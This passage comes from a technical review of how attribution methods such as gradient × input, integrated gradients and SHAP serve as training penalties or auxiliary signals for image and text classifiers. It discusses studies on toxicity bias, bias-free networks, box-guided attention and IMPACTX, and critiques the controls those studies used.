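| IG penalty | 0.960 | 0.952 |

The penalty did best on both, and the toxicity of "I am gay" fell to 0.141. The second and third rows are useful controls because they use the same list of words without attributions. The experiment does not show whether a penalty on gradient × input, which takes less compute, would have done as well.

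Liu and Avci also set a target attribution of 1 for known toxic words and report that this helped when training data were scarce. A target of 0 is easy to interpret, but a target of 1 conflicts with completeness. Because the output is a probability, all the attributions in a comment can add up to at most 1. If a comment contains two toxic words and both reach their target, the attributions of the other words must add up to −1 or less. The target can still help training, but its exact value has little meaning.

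### Training bias-free networks

In bias-free ReLU networks, gradient × input gives the same values as IG but needs only one gradient. Hesse and colleagues first checked whether these values are better than other attributions that take one gradient. They ran a removal test on a bias-free AlexNet, blurring the pixels with the least positive attributions first, so a good map keeps the logit of the target class high. Gradient × input and 128-step IG both scored 7.38, as the theorem implies. Expected gradients with one sample scored 5.41, the plain gradient 3.87 and a random order 3.81.

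The plain gradient did so poorly because its sign does not show whether a pixel's current value supports the class. When the test first removed the pixels with the largest absolute attributions, the plain gradient did slightly better than IG. A penalty that treats positive and negative attributions differently should therefore be more sensitive to the choice of method than one that squares them.

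For the training experiment, Hesse and colleagues used a health survey of 13,000 people, with 118 attributes such as age and blood pressure. A small network had to predict who would still be alive ten years later. To imitate a shortage of data, they drew 200 small datasets with 100 people each for training and validation. The penalty rewarded networks that concentrate their attributions on few attributes:

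$$\Omega = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_j |\bar a_i - \bar a_j|}{m \sum_i \bar a_i}.$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the average attribution of attribute $i$ over a batch of $m$ people. If four attributes have averages of 1, 1, 1 and 1, all the differences are zero, so the penalty is zero. With averages of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the penalty is $-6/m$, so minimising the penalty favours uneven averages.

The bias-free network with gradient × input had a higher average AUROC than networks trained with the plain gradient, the gradient of the log output or expected gradients with one sample. Removing the biases alone had almost no effect on AUROC, so the change of network does not by itself explain the gain. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match the bias-free network and did slightly better with more. Hesse and colleagues attribute this small advantage to the biases and to a more flexible choice of baseline.

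They then measured what 32 samples would cost on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, in batches of two:

| | Time per training step | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients, 32 samples | 1.12 s | 14.57 GB |
| Gradient × input, no biases | 0.0086 s | 4.21 GB |

The time differs by a factor of about 130. The number of gradients accounts for a factor of only 32, so the rest must come from how the software handles the samples. Another implementation might narrow the gap.

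This is good evidence that one gradient is enough for a useful penalty if the developer can remove the network's biases. It is weaker evidence that the attributions are reliable as amounts, because multiplying all of them by 10 leaves $\Omega$ unchanged, so the penalty depends only on how they are distributed. The comparison also leaves out gradient × input on the network with biases, which most developers would have to use.

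### Guiding classifiers towards objects

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, penalised attributions to make image classifiers rely on objects instead of backgrounds. A network that often sees bicycles with riders may learn to treat a person as evidence for a bicycle. They used boxes drawn around the objects in Pascal VOC and COCO images, and penalised attribution outside the boxes for the class being explained. Because an image can contain several classes, they chose one at random at each training step and computed the attribution map for that class only.

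They compared four penalties. The energy loss is minus the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, which is close to the summed concentration score of Gu and colleagues but has no threshold. The $L_1$ loss divides the positive attributions by their maximum, then compares them with a target of 1 inside the box and 0 outside. A cross-entropy loss also encourages high values inside the box but ignores those outside. RRR* penalises only squared attributions outside the box.

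An invented map with four pixels shows how much these choices matter. The box covers the first two pixels, and lower losses are better.

| Map | Energy | $L_1$ | Cross-entropy | RRR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0, 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 2, 0 | −0.80 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first map keeps all attribution inside the box, and the second puts a fifth of it outside. The $L_1$ and cross-entropy losses are still lower for the second map because it fills the box evenly. Nearly every box also contains background, so rewarding even coverage is a poor incentive. Rao and colleagues found that the energy loss led networks to focus on the objects within the boxes, even though the boxes do not trace the objects.

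They report that guidance worked when as little as 1% of the training images had boxes, and when the boxes fitted badly. A few boxes also improved generalisation to new backgrounds on Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset where land birds always appear on land in training but equally often on land and water in the test. This improvement is stronger evidence that guidance works than a higher share of attribution inside the box, because the energy loss optimises that share directly.

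The study includes gradient × input, IG, Grad-CAM and the maps of B-cos networks, at the input and at deeper layers. It tests gradient × input and IG on different networks, so it does not supply the missing comparison between them. To save computation, Rao and colleagues computed IG on a bias-free ResNet-50, where it equals gradient × input and needs no numerical integration. Any difference between the results labelled "gradient × input" and "IG" therefore comes from the two networks, which were trained with the same attribution formula.

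In a bias-free network, the attributions add up to the logit, so if the penalty removes all positive attribution outside the box, any positive logit must come from pixels inside it. With biases, gradient × input leaves out the local intercept, which can depend on the background. The background can then raise the logit even when the map lies entirely within the box. Developers who use the penalty on a network with biases should therefore test it by changing the background.

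### Learning to predict attribution maps

Attribution maps could reveal the label when they are fed to a second classifier, a problem that a training penalty does not have. The true class is known during training but not in use. If the second classifier is trained on maps computed for the true class, it might learn to read the label from the map, much as the position of one pixel revealed the label in L2X. It might then fail when it receives a map for a wrongly predicted class.

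Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACTX*, avoid this by teaching the network to predict the useful part of the map from the image:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Compute an attribution map for the true class of every training image.
3. Freeze the classifier's feature extractor and add a second branch, which compresses the image into 512 numbers. A decoder must reconstruct the attribution map from these numbers.
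4. Train a final classifier on the frozen features and the 512 numbers together.

Steps 3 and 4 happen at the same time, with the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \cdot \text{squared error of the reconstructed map}.$$

The true label affects the 512 numbers only through training. For a new image, the second branch computes them from the pixels alone, so the network needs neither the label nor an attribution method. The final classifier never receives the computed map.

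The maps come from SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, not from gradients. Apicella and colleagues used a version that hides parts of the image, with 2,000 evaluations per map. This was practical because they computed the maps only once. The table gives the accuracy on three image datasets before and after adding the second branch.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
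| LeNet-5 | 67.96% → 70.65% | 36.23% → 39.49% | 52.59% → 55.86% |
| MobileNet | 94.63% → 96.27% | 76.72% → 79.37% | 91.07% → 95.79% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 98.06% → 98.38% | 87.88% → 89.06% | 98.76% → 99.00% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 4.7 percentage points. But the original networks lack the second branch, which is nearly a second copy of the network and also learns from the class labels. The extra capacity could explain some or all of the gain. A fair control would keep both branches and set $\lambda$ to zero, or train the decoder on maps shuffled between images. The search for the best $\lambda$ covered only values from 0.2 to 1.4, so it did not include zero.

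Two other methods that use maps to improve a classifier gained less in almost every case. One of them, WAE, also uses SHAP, and its accuracy was always within half a percentage point of the original network's. This suggests that the design of the second branch matters at least as much as the maps.

### Direct comparisons between the two methods

None of these experiments isolates the choice between gradient × input and IG on an ordinary network:

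| Study | Values used | What it can show about the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Plain gradients at hidden layers | Nothing direct |
| Jha and colleagues | IG divided by the input | How average gradients work as a guide to sampling |
| Riedlinger and colleagues | Gradients with respect to weights | Nothing, as these are not attributions |
| Liu and Avci | IG | Whether an IG penalty helps |
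| Hesse and colleagues | Gradient × input without biases | How values equal to IG compare with other single-gradient penalties |
| Rao and colleagues | Both, on different networks | No separate effect of the method |
| Apicella and colleagues | SHAP | Nothing direct |

For training penalties, a developer could settle the question by fine-tuning two copies of a pretrained network with biases, one with each method, using the same boxes and energy loss. IG with 10 or 20 steps would keep the computation manageable, provided that its completeness gap stayed small. The test should measure accuracy on images with changed backgrounds, since each network will have learned to score well on its own maps.
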